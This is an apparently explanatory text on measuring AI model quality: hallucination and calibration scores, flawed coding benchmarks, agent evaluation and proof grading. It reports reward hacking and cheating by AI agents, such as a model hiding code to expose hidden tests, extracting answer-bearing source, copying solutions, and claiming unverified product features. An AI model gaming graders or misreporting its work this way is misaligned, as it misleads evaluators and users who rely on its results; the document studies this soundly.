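| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 13.3% | 64.3% | 59.7 | 31% |
| o3 | 57.0% | 1.9% | 58.2% | 57.6 | 41% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.6% | 49.6% | 24.2 | 16% |
| o4 mini | 20.4% | 10.5% | 22.9% | 21.6 | 69% |

On plain accuracy, o3 scores higher than GPT-5, and o4 mini scores four points higher than GPT-5 mini. But o4 mini also gave wrong answers to more than half of all the questions that GPT-5 mini answered correctly or left unanswered. F<sub>1</sub>, which here combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly, reverses both rankings.

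AA-Omniscience penalises wrong answers directly. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe how Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, made 6,000 difficult questions from authoritative sources in fields such as law, health and software. The prompt tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. If c answers are correct, p partially correct, i incorrect and a not attempted, then

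$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{c}{c+p+i+a},\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a},\qquad \text{net score}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}.$$

Partial answers are accurate but have the wrong level of detail, such as "25" when the question asks for a figure to one decimal place and the key has 24.8. The original grading prompt was inconsistent about this. The grader had to accept "100.2 million" for a key of 100 million but mark "28.1 million" as partial for a key of 28 million.

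At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%. Scores have since risen sharply, even though Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions in October 2026, which lowered most models' scores.

At the start of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, 68%, and a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, so Fable answered about 68 − 46 = 22% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, was therefore 22/32, or about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Its accuracy c, as a fraction, satisfies c − 0.11(1 − c) = 0.54,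 which gives about 59%.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 11% |

The percentages are approximate because the published figures are rounded. Fable answers more questions correctly, but Carbon is much less likely to give a wrong answer. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version might subtract only half a point for each wrong answer. On that scale, Fable would score 57 and Carbon about 56.

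A model's hallucination rate can be much higher than the share of its answers that are wrong. Fable's rate was 69%, but if none of its answers were partial, it attempted 90% of the questions and got about a quarter of those wrong. The rate also depends on accuracy. If two models each answer 10% of questions wrongly, the one with 50% accuracy has a rate of 20% and the one with 85% accuracy has a rate of 67%. A low rate doesn't ensure a high net score. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, but wasn't among the top three for net score, so it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly.

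### Public and private questions

Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps the rest private. Models trained on the published questions should score higher on those than on the private ones. Across 86 models, the net scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.991, and the public scores were 0.2 points lower on average. These results give no sign that models in general gained from seeing the public questions.

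A single model could still have gained, because models with very different scores produce a high correlation even if one of them has an advantage of several points. The gap for each model therefore matters more than the correlation. Chance also limits how small a gain the comparison can detect. With 600 questions in the original public set, the public score of a model with Fable's mix of right and wrong answers has a standard error of about 3.4 points.

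The original public set also matched the private one partly because Jackson and colleagues selected questions that gave similar results for the models they had at the time. Models released later provide a fairer test of how well the two sets match.

### Rewards for guessing

A student who loses nothing for a wrong answer should never leave a question blank. Kalai and colleagues apply this reasoning to language models in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). As Jackson and colleagues summarise it, most benchmarks reward guessing over abstaining, which reinforces overconfidence when developers train models to do well on them.

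The argument about incentives is simple to state. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a blank 0, and a wrong answer −λ. A model with a chance p of being right expects p − λ(1 − p) points from answering, so it should answer whenever

$$p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

If wrong answers carry no penalty, even a wild guess has a positive expected score. With a penalty of 1, as in AA-Omniscience, guessing raises the expected score only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 9 raises this threshold to 90%. The F<sub>1</sub> score in FACTS also discourages wild guesses, but less strictly, because an extra guess raises the score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. For example, a model with an F<sub>1</sub> of 60 gains by answering whenever its answer is more than 30% likely to be right.

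Fan and colleagues found behaviour that fits this account. In a separate test of 350 short questions, models tended to abstain when asked about artworks or research papers that the researchers had invented, but often answered wrongly about obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model's training data usually contains traces of an obscure work, so a guess has some chance of being right. This is only a hypothesis, since the models might have believed their wrong answers instead of guessing.

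Benchmark scoring is probably only part of the explanation. GPT-5 mini and o4 mini come from the same company and faced much the same public benchmarks, yet one declined to answer two-thirds of the FACTS questions and the other a tenth. Developers can evidently train a model to abstain even when many benchmarks don't reward it. Human approval is another incentive. The shopping assistant learned to claim unverified product features because simulated customers liked its answers, and judges that favour assertive wording when answers tie create a similar incentive. A new benchmark formula would not remove these incentives or help with false beliefs, because a model that is wrongly 90% sure of an answer should still give it when the penalty for an error is 1.

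Penalties for wrong answers can also reward too much caution. A model that refused every question would have scored 0 at AA-Omniscience's launch and ranked fourth of 36. Jackson and colleagues note that no model came close to this, since the most cautious still attempted 42% of the questions. Failed attempts are also not always harmful. Artificial Analysis accepts in its launch article, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), that attempts that might not work are useful in tasks such as writing new code. A test can catch code that fails, but a reader who asks for a date often can't tell that the answer is wrong.

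### Calibration

Whether a model answers or abstains shows only whether its confidence is above some threshold. To test calibration more fully, an evaluator asks for a probability with each answer and checks how often answers with the same stated probability are correct. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it states 70% confidence.

The *Brier score* summarises the errors in these probabilities. For N answers,

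$$B=\frac{(p_1-o_1)^2+(p_2-o_2)^2+\dots+(p_N-o_N)^2}{N},$$

where p<sub>j</sub> is the stated probability that answer j is right, and o<sub>j</sub> is 1 if it is right and 0 if it isn't. Lower is better, and a model that always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose that three models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right.

| Model | Stated confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on every question | 0.33 |
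| B | 60% on every question | 0.24 |
| C | 90% on 50 questions, of which 45 are right; 30% on the other 50, of which 15 are right | 0.15 |

For model A, each right answer contributes 0.1² = 0.01 and each wrong one 0.9² = 0.81, so the average is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. Models B and C are both perfectly calibrated, but C scores better because its probabilities help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, while B gives every answer the same probability. Because the Brier score measures more than calibration, a report on calibration should also compare stated confidence with the share of right answers at each confidence level.

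A perfectly calibrated model can have a high hallucination rate, although Jackson and colleagues treat a low rate as a sign of good calibration. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and estimates that chance accurately. Under AA-Omniscience's rules, it should answer every question, which gives it a net score of 20 and a hallucination rate of 100%, the worst possible.

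Stated confidence also differs from confident wording. "The probability that it was Carl Ginet is 60%" is blunt but expresses considerable doubt. "I'd say it was Carl Ginet" sounds tentative but may only be polite. An evaluator can score a stated probability directly, but to score a word such as "probably", they have to collect many answers in which the model uses it and count how many are right.

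### False evidence, padding and omissions

Reference material and the labels based on it also contain errors. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's claims that annotators had marked as unsupported. Wikipedia contradicted itself in one case, and the annotators had made a mistake in three. One of these mistakes concerned a man's work for a newspaper, which Wikipedia mentioned on the newspaper's page but not on his. Disputed claims are even harder to assess with FActScore, because it assumes that the source doesn't contradict itself and that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim.

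Methods differ in how they count claims that are true but irrelevant. FActScore leaves irrelevant claims in the denominator, so they lower the score even if they are true. PerplexityAI, for example, often copied search results that had little to do with the person in question. Without the irrelevant claims, its precision would be about 85% instead of 71.5%. VeriScore has no separate step to remove irrelevant claims, and those that are checkable and true raise both precision and recall. A model could therefore improve its score by adding well-known facts that the reader didn't ask for.

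An answer can have high precision and still omit important facts. Min and colleagues give the example of a high-precision biography of Mary I of England that begins by saying she became queen but never explains how she returned to the line of succession after being excluded from it. FActScore gives every fact equal weight, so leaving this out affects the score no more than leaving out a detail about her childhood. Counting claims up to K doesn't help either, since any other true claim would count just as much.

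For questions about images, Cheng and colleagues had people list the facts a satisfactory answer needs. An answer passes only if a judge finds that it covers those facts and contradicts nothing known. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than GPT-5 on coverage (67.7% against 59.9%) but worse on avoiding contradictions (58.8% against 64.7%). One description of a mural included all four essential facts but failed because it gave the wrong place and colour for the artist's signature. When the judge reported a contradiction, human annotators agreed only 63% of the time.

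None of these checks reliably covers the links between claims. Song and colleagues discuss a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A search may confirm both the victory and the reputation without showing that the victory strengthened the reputation. If the checker splits the sentence into those two facts, the causal claim goes unchecked and the answer gets full marks. If it keeps the sentence whole, as VeriScore is meant to, the search will often be inconclusive. A claim-by-claim check would also pass the student who struck out the sixes in 16/64, since both numbers contain a six and the fraction does equal 1/4.

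## Measuring whether the problem was solved

An evaluator measures problem-solving success by checking only the final result, and the method depends on the task. The evaluator can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with a key, or run a program on test inputs to see whether it works correctly. If the model is an *agent*, which acts through tools such as a web browser or a command line, the evaluator may inspect a calendar or database that it changed. If the result is a research paper, an expert has to read it.

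All of these checks can accept a wrong result, which the false positive rate measures, or reject a right one. The *false negative rate* is the share of right results that a check rejects.

### Matching a final answer

Suppose the task is again to simplify 16/64, and a program compares the model's answer with the key, 1/4. Comparing text would reject "one quarter", while comparing values would accept 16/64, so a model could pass by repeating the question. The evaluator therefore has to specify the form of the answer and write a program that checks both the value and the form.

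FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, has strict rules of this kind. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model submits a short Python function that returns its answer as an object of a stated type, often a whole number or an algebraic expression. A correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong or missing one earns 0. The prompt also asks for an explanation, which doesn't affect the score. A model might still pass by guessing, especially if the answer is a small number, so Epoch AI has reviewers check that shortcuts generally can't replace an understanding of the problem.

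The answer key may be wrong, or the problem may lack an assumption that its author took for granted. Either fault can cause a right answer to be marked wrong. If the key is wrong, a model that repeats the author's mistake is also marked right. Epoch AI once estimated, from second reviews of a random sample, that about 1 in 20 FrontierMath problems needed correction. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The June update corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total, about eight times the first estimate. The two reviews may have used different standards for errors, but the mathematicians who first vetted the problems evidently missed many.

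Correcting errors in FrontierMath problems raised models' scores and left their rankings broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. This suggests that the errors had mostly caused right answers to be marked wrong and had affected the models about equally.

### Running hidden tests

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and one model submits this:

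```python
def median(xs):
    return xs[len(xs) // 2]
```

The function returns whatever is in the middle of the list, without sorting the list first. Another model's function sorts the numbers and averages the middle two if the list has an even length:

```python
def median(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    m = len(s) // 2
    if len(s) % 2 == 1:
        return s[m]
    return (s[m - 1] + s[m]) / 2
```

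The evaluator runs both functions on hidden tests.

| Input | Required result | Without sorting | With sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3] | 2 | pass | pass |
| [7] | 7 | pass | pass |
| [2, 4, 9] | 4 | pass | pass |
| [3, 1, 2] | 2 | fail (returns 1) | pass |
| [1, 2, 3, 4] | 2.5 | fail (returns 3) | pass |
| [] | None | fail (error) | fail (error) |

The wrong function passes the first three tests, but the next two show that it is wrong. If the evaluator also requires the result for an empty list, the correct function fails too, even though the task description doesn't cover empty lists and stopping with an error is reasonable. Adding tests can therefore lower the false positive rate while raising the false negative rate. Wen and colleagues rewarded models for passing two easy tests, which gave the models an incentive to write programs like the wrong function.

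Real test suites have both faults. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of coding agents, consists of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the model gets a user's report of a problem and the code as it was before a programmer fixed it. The model must change the code without seeing the tests. Some of the tests failed before the programmer's fix and pass after it, and the others check that unrelated functions still work.

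OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two examples of tests that reject correct work. In a task from the pylint project, the test file imports a function called get_annotation, a name that the task description doesn't mention. A working solution that uses another name fails before the tests can run. A task from the mathematics library sympy describes one fault, but its tests come from a fix for three faults, so a model that repairs only the described fault fails.

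### How often the tests are wrong

OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% the tests required specific implementation details, in 18.8% they checked for functions the task description didn't request, and 5.1% had other problems.

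The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it picked from those that models often failed, where unfair tests are most likely. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the full 500. This selection also made the audit a poor way to find tests that are too easy to pass, since most of those would be among the tasks that models solve.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks under a researcher's supervision, and five engineers separately reviewed each one. The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) and the engineers found 249 (34.1%),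 so OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Any broken tasks that the filter missed would add to the total.

This audit also found tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all the public tasks, and the agent-assisted review did so in 4.1%. A model can therefore pass some broken tasks. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least some of them, because only 72.6% are sound. Weak tests or lucky guesses at hidden requirements could explain this.

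A model may also have found the solution instead of working it out. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, argues that evaluators must consider what an agent can look up while it works, as well as which tasks they choose.

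### What wrong tests do near the ceiling

Let s be the share of tasks that a model really solves, n the false negative rate of the tests and f their false positive rate. Then

$$\text{measured success}=s(1-n)+(1-s)f.$$

Suppose the tests reject 15% of right solutions and accept 10% of wrong ones.

| Real success | Measured success | Share of passes that are wrong | Share of failures that are right |
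|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 32.5% | 22% | 7% |
| 95% | 81.3% | 0.6% | 76% |

On the same tests, most of the weak model's failures are real, but three-quarters of the strong model's failures are correct solutions that the tests wrongly reject. An engineer studying the strong model's failures would therefore mainly find flaws in the tests rather than limits of the model.

The errors also make strong models hard to compare. Suppose a second model really solves 90% of the tasks. If the tests have the same error rates for both models, it scores 77.5%, and the five-point gap shrinks to just under four, but the order is still correct. Suppose instead that the second model was trained on some of the projects' later code and reproduces the function names that the tests require. If this lowers its false negative rate from 15% to 10%, it scores 82%, which is higher than the better model's score.

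OpenAI found signs of such knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter called edit_only, which the description didn't clearly specify. The model's written reasoning roughly identified the software version that had introduced the parameter.

In the six months before the audit, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9%, a gain of 30 tasks. This is weak evidence of better programming, because one model can pass 31 tasks that its developer considers almost impossible. It doesn't prove, however, that models gained those points from memory.

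### Inspecting the final state of a system

An agent may report that it has done a job when it hasn't, so an evaluator can ignore the report and inspect the system. Suppose an agent has to move Tuesday's budget meeting to the same time on Wednesday. The simplest check is whether the calendar has a budget meeting on Wednesday. An agent that adds the new meeting but leaves the old one in place passes this check, and so does one that moves every meeting that week by a day.

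A stricter check might look up the original entry by its ID. It would reject an agent that deleted the old meeting and created an identical one on Wednesday. Whether replacing the meeting was a mistake depends on what the user wanted. The calendar looks right, but the guests may have received a confusing cancellation.

A better check compares the whole calendar before and after, and requires that only the intended change was made. SWE-bench's tests of unrelated functions are a similar safeguard. The evaluator still has to decide in advance which side effects matter. An agent with enough access could also alter the record that the check reads, so the evaluator should keep that record where the agent can't change it.

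NIST, the US standards institute, warns from experience that this kind of gaming is especially hard to guard against when agents can run code or use the internet. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI’s agent evaluations* reports that CAISI, the institute's centre for AI standards, searched the logs of its own agent tests and found cases where agents had exploited the grader and others where they had access to the solution.

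### When the scoring rule decides the result

When an agent cheats, the evaluator has to decide how to score the run, and that choice can matter more than any difference between models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in a trial submission to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

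| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had earlier reached at least 16 hours, so Sol ranks below it under the usual rule and far above it if cheating counts as success. The estimates are unstable partly because METR has few long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks are meant to take a person 16 hours or more, as The Decoder points out, so judging a few attempts differently can change an estimate a lot.

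How to count cheating depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Someone who plans to delegate work needs to know how often the model completes it within the rules, so cheating should count as failure. This can understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success measures the ability to satisfy the grader, which is of little use to a customer. Dropping the runs with cheating changes the set of tasks, and in Sol's case it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

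Cheating that goes unnoticed counts as success under all three rules. METR believes that prompt wording affects how often models cheat, so the same model might score differently with different instructions. METR relied on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI, to judge that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. METR advises readers not to treat the post as formal oversight, since OpenAI had to approve it before publication.

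### Asking whether an expert would accept the work

Code that passes tests isn't always code that someone would use. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes enter a project, to review 296 AI-written changes for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks from three projects. Except in a small side experiment, the maintainers saw only changes that had passed the automatic tests. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

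The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. METR divided the models' approval rates by this figure, so a model with 34% approval gets an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests weren't good enough to merge. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points below the test scores.

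Some of the changes that maintainers rejected didn't fix the reported problem, or broke other code, so the tests had accepted wrong solutions. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. These working changes are successes if the task was only to fix the fault, but failures if it was to produce a change the project could accept. A single rejection rate doesn't separate the two kinds of rejection, so an evaluator should also publish the reasons.

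In the side experiment, maintainers reviewed changes that had *failed* the tests and found a valid one for only 1 of 27 tasks. This result and OpenAI's audit could both be right, because OpenAI looked for tests that would reject some correct solution, while METR checked whether the tests had rejected a solution that a maintainer would accept. The models' failed solutions may have been wrong even where the tests were flawed. With only 27 tasks, the real rate could also be several times higher.

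The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their changes after a review, so METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that uses maintainers' judgment to score solutions. More than 20 maintainers wrote its 150 tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. Each task has a rubric that includes *blockers*, criteria a solution must meet for the maintainer to accept the change. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets. Tests check the program's behaviour, an automatic rule limits which files the agent may change, and a model judges readability and style. Any tests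 the agent writes must fail on the original faulty code, to show that they detect the fault.

One FrontierCode task is to write a function for printing warnings throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output is identical to the approved solution's, so the solution would pass a test of behaviour. FrontierCode gives it zero because a blocker requires the whole warning to go through the function. The maintainer's reason is that a later change to the function could otherwise split the message. This is sensible, but a user who only wanted the warnings to appear correctly would call the task solved.

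The maintainers also try to break their own rubrics. They write a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution to see whether it passes, and a valid but unusual one to see whether it fails. This takes little effort and can reveal both kinds of error in any of the checks described here.

FrontierCode's accuracy claims come from its developer, Cognition, which sells a coding agent. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer false positives than other benchmarks in one place and 81% fewer misclassifications of any kind in another, which are different claims. At launch in June 2026, Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These scores are now out of date. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that a revised version gives zero to runs that looked up the solution online, and that Cognition's leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0.

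### Research without an answer key

Open-ended research has no tests to pass, so only experts can judge whether it succeeded. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to produce its own paper. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's version.

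The agents searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and the researchers had to fix only one bug, in the agent software itself. Nine of the 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Whether the agents succeeded therefore depends on the measure, because both ran the experiments but neither answered the question.

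The reviewers objected mainly to the evidence. The agent working on the data question had tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no useful ones existed. Reviewer Viet Nguyen called this "a huge leap". Both reviewers also found the writing dense and hard to follow, even though the researchers had already asked the agents for more readable versions. This may have lowered the scores, but clearer writing would not have fixed the gap in the argument.

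The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own approach to the same question, so they may have been harsher than usual. Blind review can be unreliable too. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, so a single verdict on a borderline paper means little. But scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 are well below the borderline. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would succeed at research in general.

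The agents could also request reviews from AI systems, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. That reviewer never recommended acceptance in any round of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts. Before relying on this reviewer in place of an expert, someone would have to test it on good papers too, to find how often it wrongly rejects them.

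## Measuring whether the reasoning is valid

A solution can pass a check of its claims and a check of its final answer without proving anything. Suppose the task is to find the largest whole number that divides n² − 1 for every odd number n, and a student writes:

1. Write n as 2k + 1. Then n² − 1 = 4k(k + 1).
2. For k = 1, 2 and 3, the product k(k + 1) is 2, 6 and 12, so it is always even.
3. Therefore 8 divides n² − 1 for every odd n.
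4. For n = 3, n² − 1 is exactly 8, so no larger number works. The answer is 8.

The answer is right, and every statement is true. But step 2 draws a conclusion about all values of k from only three. A valid argument would be that k and k + 1 are consecutive numbers, so one of them is even.

Evaluators can catch such a step in three main ways. From least to most strict, they can label the first wrong step, grade the whole proof against a rubric, or have a computer check a version of the proof written in a formal language. All three methods check the written steps, so they measure validity and not faithfulness.

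### Labelling the first wrong step

To label a solution, an evaluator splits it into steps, reads from the top and marks the first one that doesn't follow from the problem and the earlier steps. In the student's solution this is step 2. The evaluator stops there because evaluators who agree on the first error may still disagree about the later steps. Step 3 follows from step 2, so one evaluator might count three of the four steps as valid, a step validity rate of 75%, while another might reject everything that depends on step 2 and count only one, a rate of 25%.

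In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) also classified the errors they found in 90 solutions that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote to problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. Their categories include circular reasoning, invented facts, calculation mistakes and proof by example, which is what the student did in step 2. Gemini made that naive mistake less often than the older models in an earlier study.

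A label marks where someone found a fault, so others can check it. A solution without a label may still contain a fault that the evaluator missed. A label also doesn't show how serious the error is. Adding one sentence would fix the student's step 2, whereas an error in the central idea of another proof may make that proof impossible to repair.

Developers have automated this kind of checking by training *process reward models* to score each step of a solution. Sun and colleagues found that these models, like general-purpose ones, often overlooked flawed reasoning when the final answer was right.

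### Grading a whole proof against a rubric

A rubric for a proof, often called a marking scheme, measures how much of the argument is in place. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) used schemes with three parts: checkpoints that earn points, arguments that earn none, and deductions for typical mistakes. The maximum score is 7, as at the IMO. A scheme for the student's problem might give 2 points for reaching 4k(k + 1), 3 for proving that k(k + 1) is even, 2 for showing that no number larger than 8 works, and none for testing small cases. The student would get 4 points.

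Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the grading schemes from reference solutions, and experts judged about 85% of them reasonable and high-quality. The experts' main complaint about early drafts was that many gave points for stating a lemma (an intermediate result) without proving it. A scheme based on one solution can also be unfair to someone who solves the problem another way, so Ma and colleagues told their human graders to credit any valid method.

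Full marks mean that a qualified grader found every required part of the argument and no serious gap. But graders don't always agree. In Ma and colleagues' study, more than one expert scored 41% of the proofs, and the scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

What counts as a gap also depends on the reader. *QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Bavandpour et al., 2026) provides two rubrics for university-level problems. The expert rubric lets a proof skip steps that are trivial to a specialist. The course rubric follows an undergraduate syllabus and penalises proofs that use an advanced theorem without deriving it, so it can reject a proof that the expert rubric accepts.

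### Checking a formal proof

Lean is a programming language in which people and models can write mathematical statements and proofs. Its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules, so tone, length and impressive vocabulary have no effect. The checker would reject the student's step 2 because three cases don't prove a claim about every k.

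Lean checks only the proof of the formal statement, which may differ from the original problem. The student's problem asks for the largest number that divides n² − 1 for every odd n. If the translator leaves out "largest", Lean would accept a proof that 4 always divides n² − 1, even though the correct answer is 8.

Mistranslations can be harder to see than this. Consider the claim that n² − 3n is never negative when n is a natural number. It is false, because n = 1 gives −2. But subtraction between natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 1 − 3 is 0, and a careless translation is provable in one line:

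```lean
theorem never_negative (n : ℕ) : 0 ≤ n^2 - 3*n := Nat.zero_le _
```

Someone who understands both the mathematics and Lean therefore has to compare the two statements and any definitions they use. For a long proof, this is still much less work than checking every step.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced the release of 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI said that the results without them could contain errors. When a result has a Lean proof, a mathematician mainly has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the theorem claimed in the manuscript. For the rest, an expert has to read the whole argument, so the number of manuscripts doesn't show how many theorems the model has proved.

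Models in 2025 were much worse at formal proofs than at ordinary written ones. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) had human judges check written proofs for 114 problems from a university competition. The judges accepted almost 83% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's proofs, while the best formal model in the comparison solved less than 19% of the full set from which those problems came. A more elaborate system, Seed-Prover, reached 50%. Gemini's figure may include faulty proofs that the judges accepted but Lean would have rejected.

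Evaluators can avoid translation by posing the problem in formal notation. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) does this with ProofGrid, a set of 15 tasks in elementary logic and equations, using notation simple enough to explain in a short prompt. Its checker tolerates minor slips in notation and reports the first substantive error, so it labels steps without relying on anyone's judgment. It can't assess the prose arguments that people usually ask models for.

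### Right answers without valid proofs

Dekoninck and colleagues measured how often a right answer comes with a valid proof. They collected 5,062 proofs by six models for 1,010 problems, most of them from high-school competitions. The 13 judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of their country's selection for it. They saw each proof without the model's name, marked it correct or incorrect and gave reasons.

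When two judges marked the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time. If each judge errs independently with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$(1-p)^2+p^2=0.904,$$

which gives p ≈ 5%. The true rate is probably higher, because two judges are likely to miss the same well-hidden error. Dekoninck and colleagues report that most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked something.

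For 112 problems with a final answer, the researchers kept only the solutions with correct answers and asked the judges to check the proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 had similar scores on final answers. Requiring a valid proof too lowered Gemini's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. A correct proof appeared in 59.5% of o3's answers.

IMO-Bench, a group of tests from Google DeepMind, allows a broader comparison. Luong, Hwang and colleagues tested models on 400 olympiad problems with short answers and another 60 that required a full proof (*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, 2025). A model checked the short answers against a key, and human experts graded the proofs from 0 to 7. The table gives the share of short answers that were correct and the share of available points that the proofs earned.

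| Model | Short answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 80.0% | 89.0% | 65.7% |
| Grok 4 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2% | 55.2% | 17.6% |
| o4-mini | 67.9% | 37.6% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 59.0% | 20.0% |
| o3 | 61.1% | 54.8% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 60.8% | 29.0% | 3.8% |

The models rank differently on short answers and basic proofs. o4-mini beat o3 by almost 7 points on short answers but trailed it by 17 on basic proofs. DeepSeek R1 matched o3 on short answers but earned about half as many points on basic proofs. Someone choosing a model for its reasoning could therefore easily pick the wrong one by relying on short-answer scores. The gap between a model's short-answer and proof scores is less informative than these rankings. It doesn't measure the share of right answers with invalid proofs, because the problems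 differ and the proofs earn partial credit.

Deep Think is the exception, doing better on basic proofs than on short answers. The version in the table reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 IMO. Google used IMO-Bench while developing this model, which may have helped its score. But it also scored 61.1% on the 18 advanced problems that IMO medallists wrote specially for the test, while no other company's model reached 18%.

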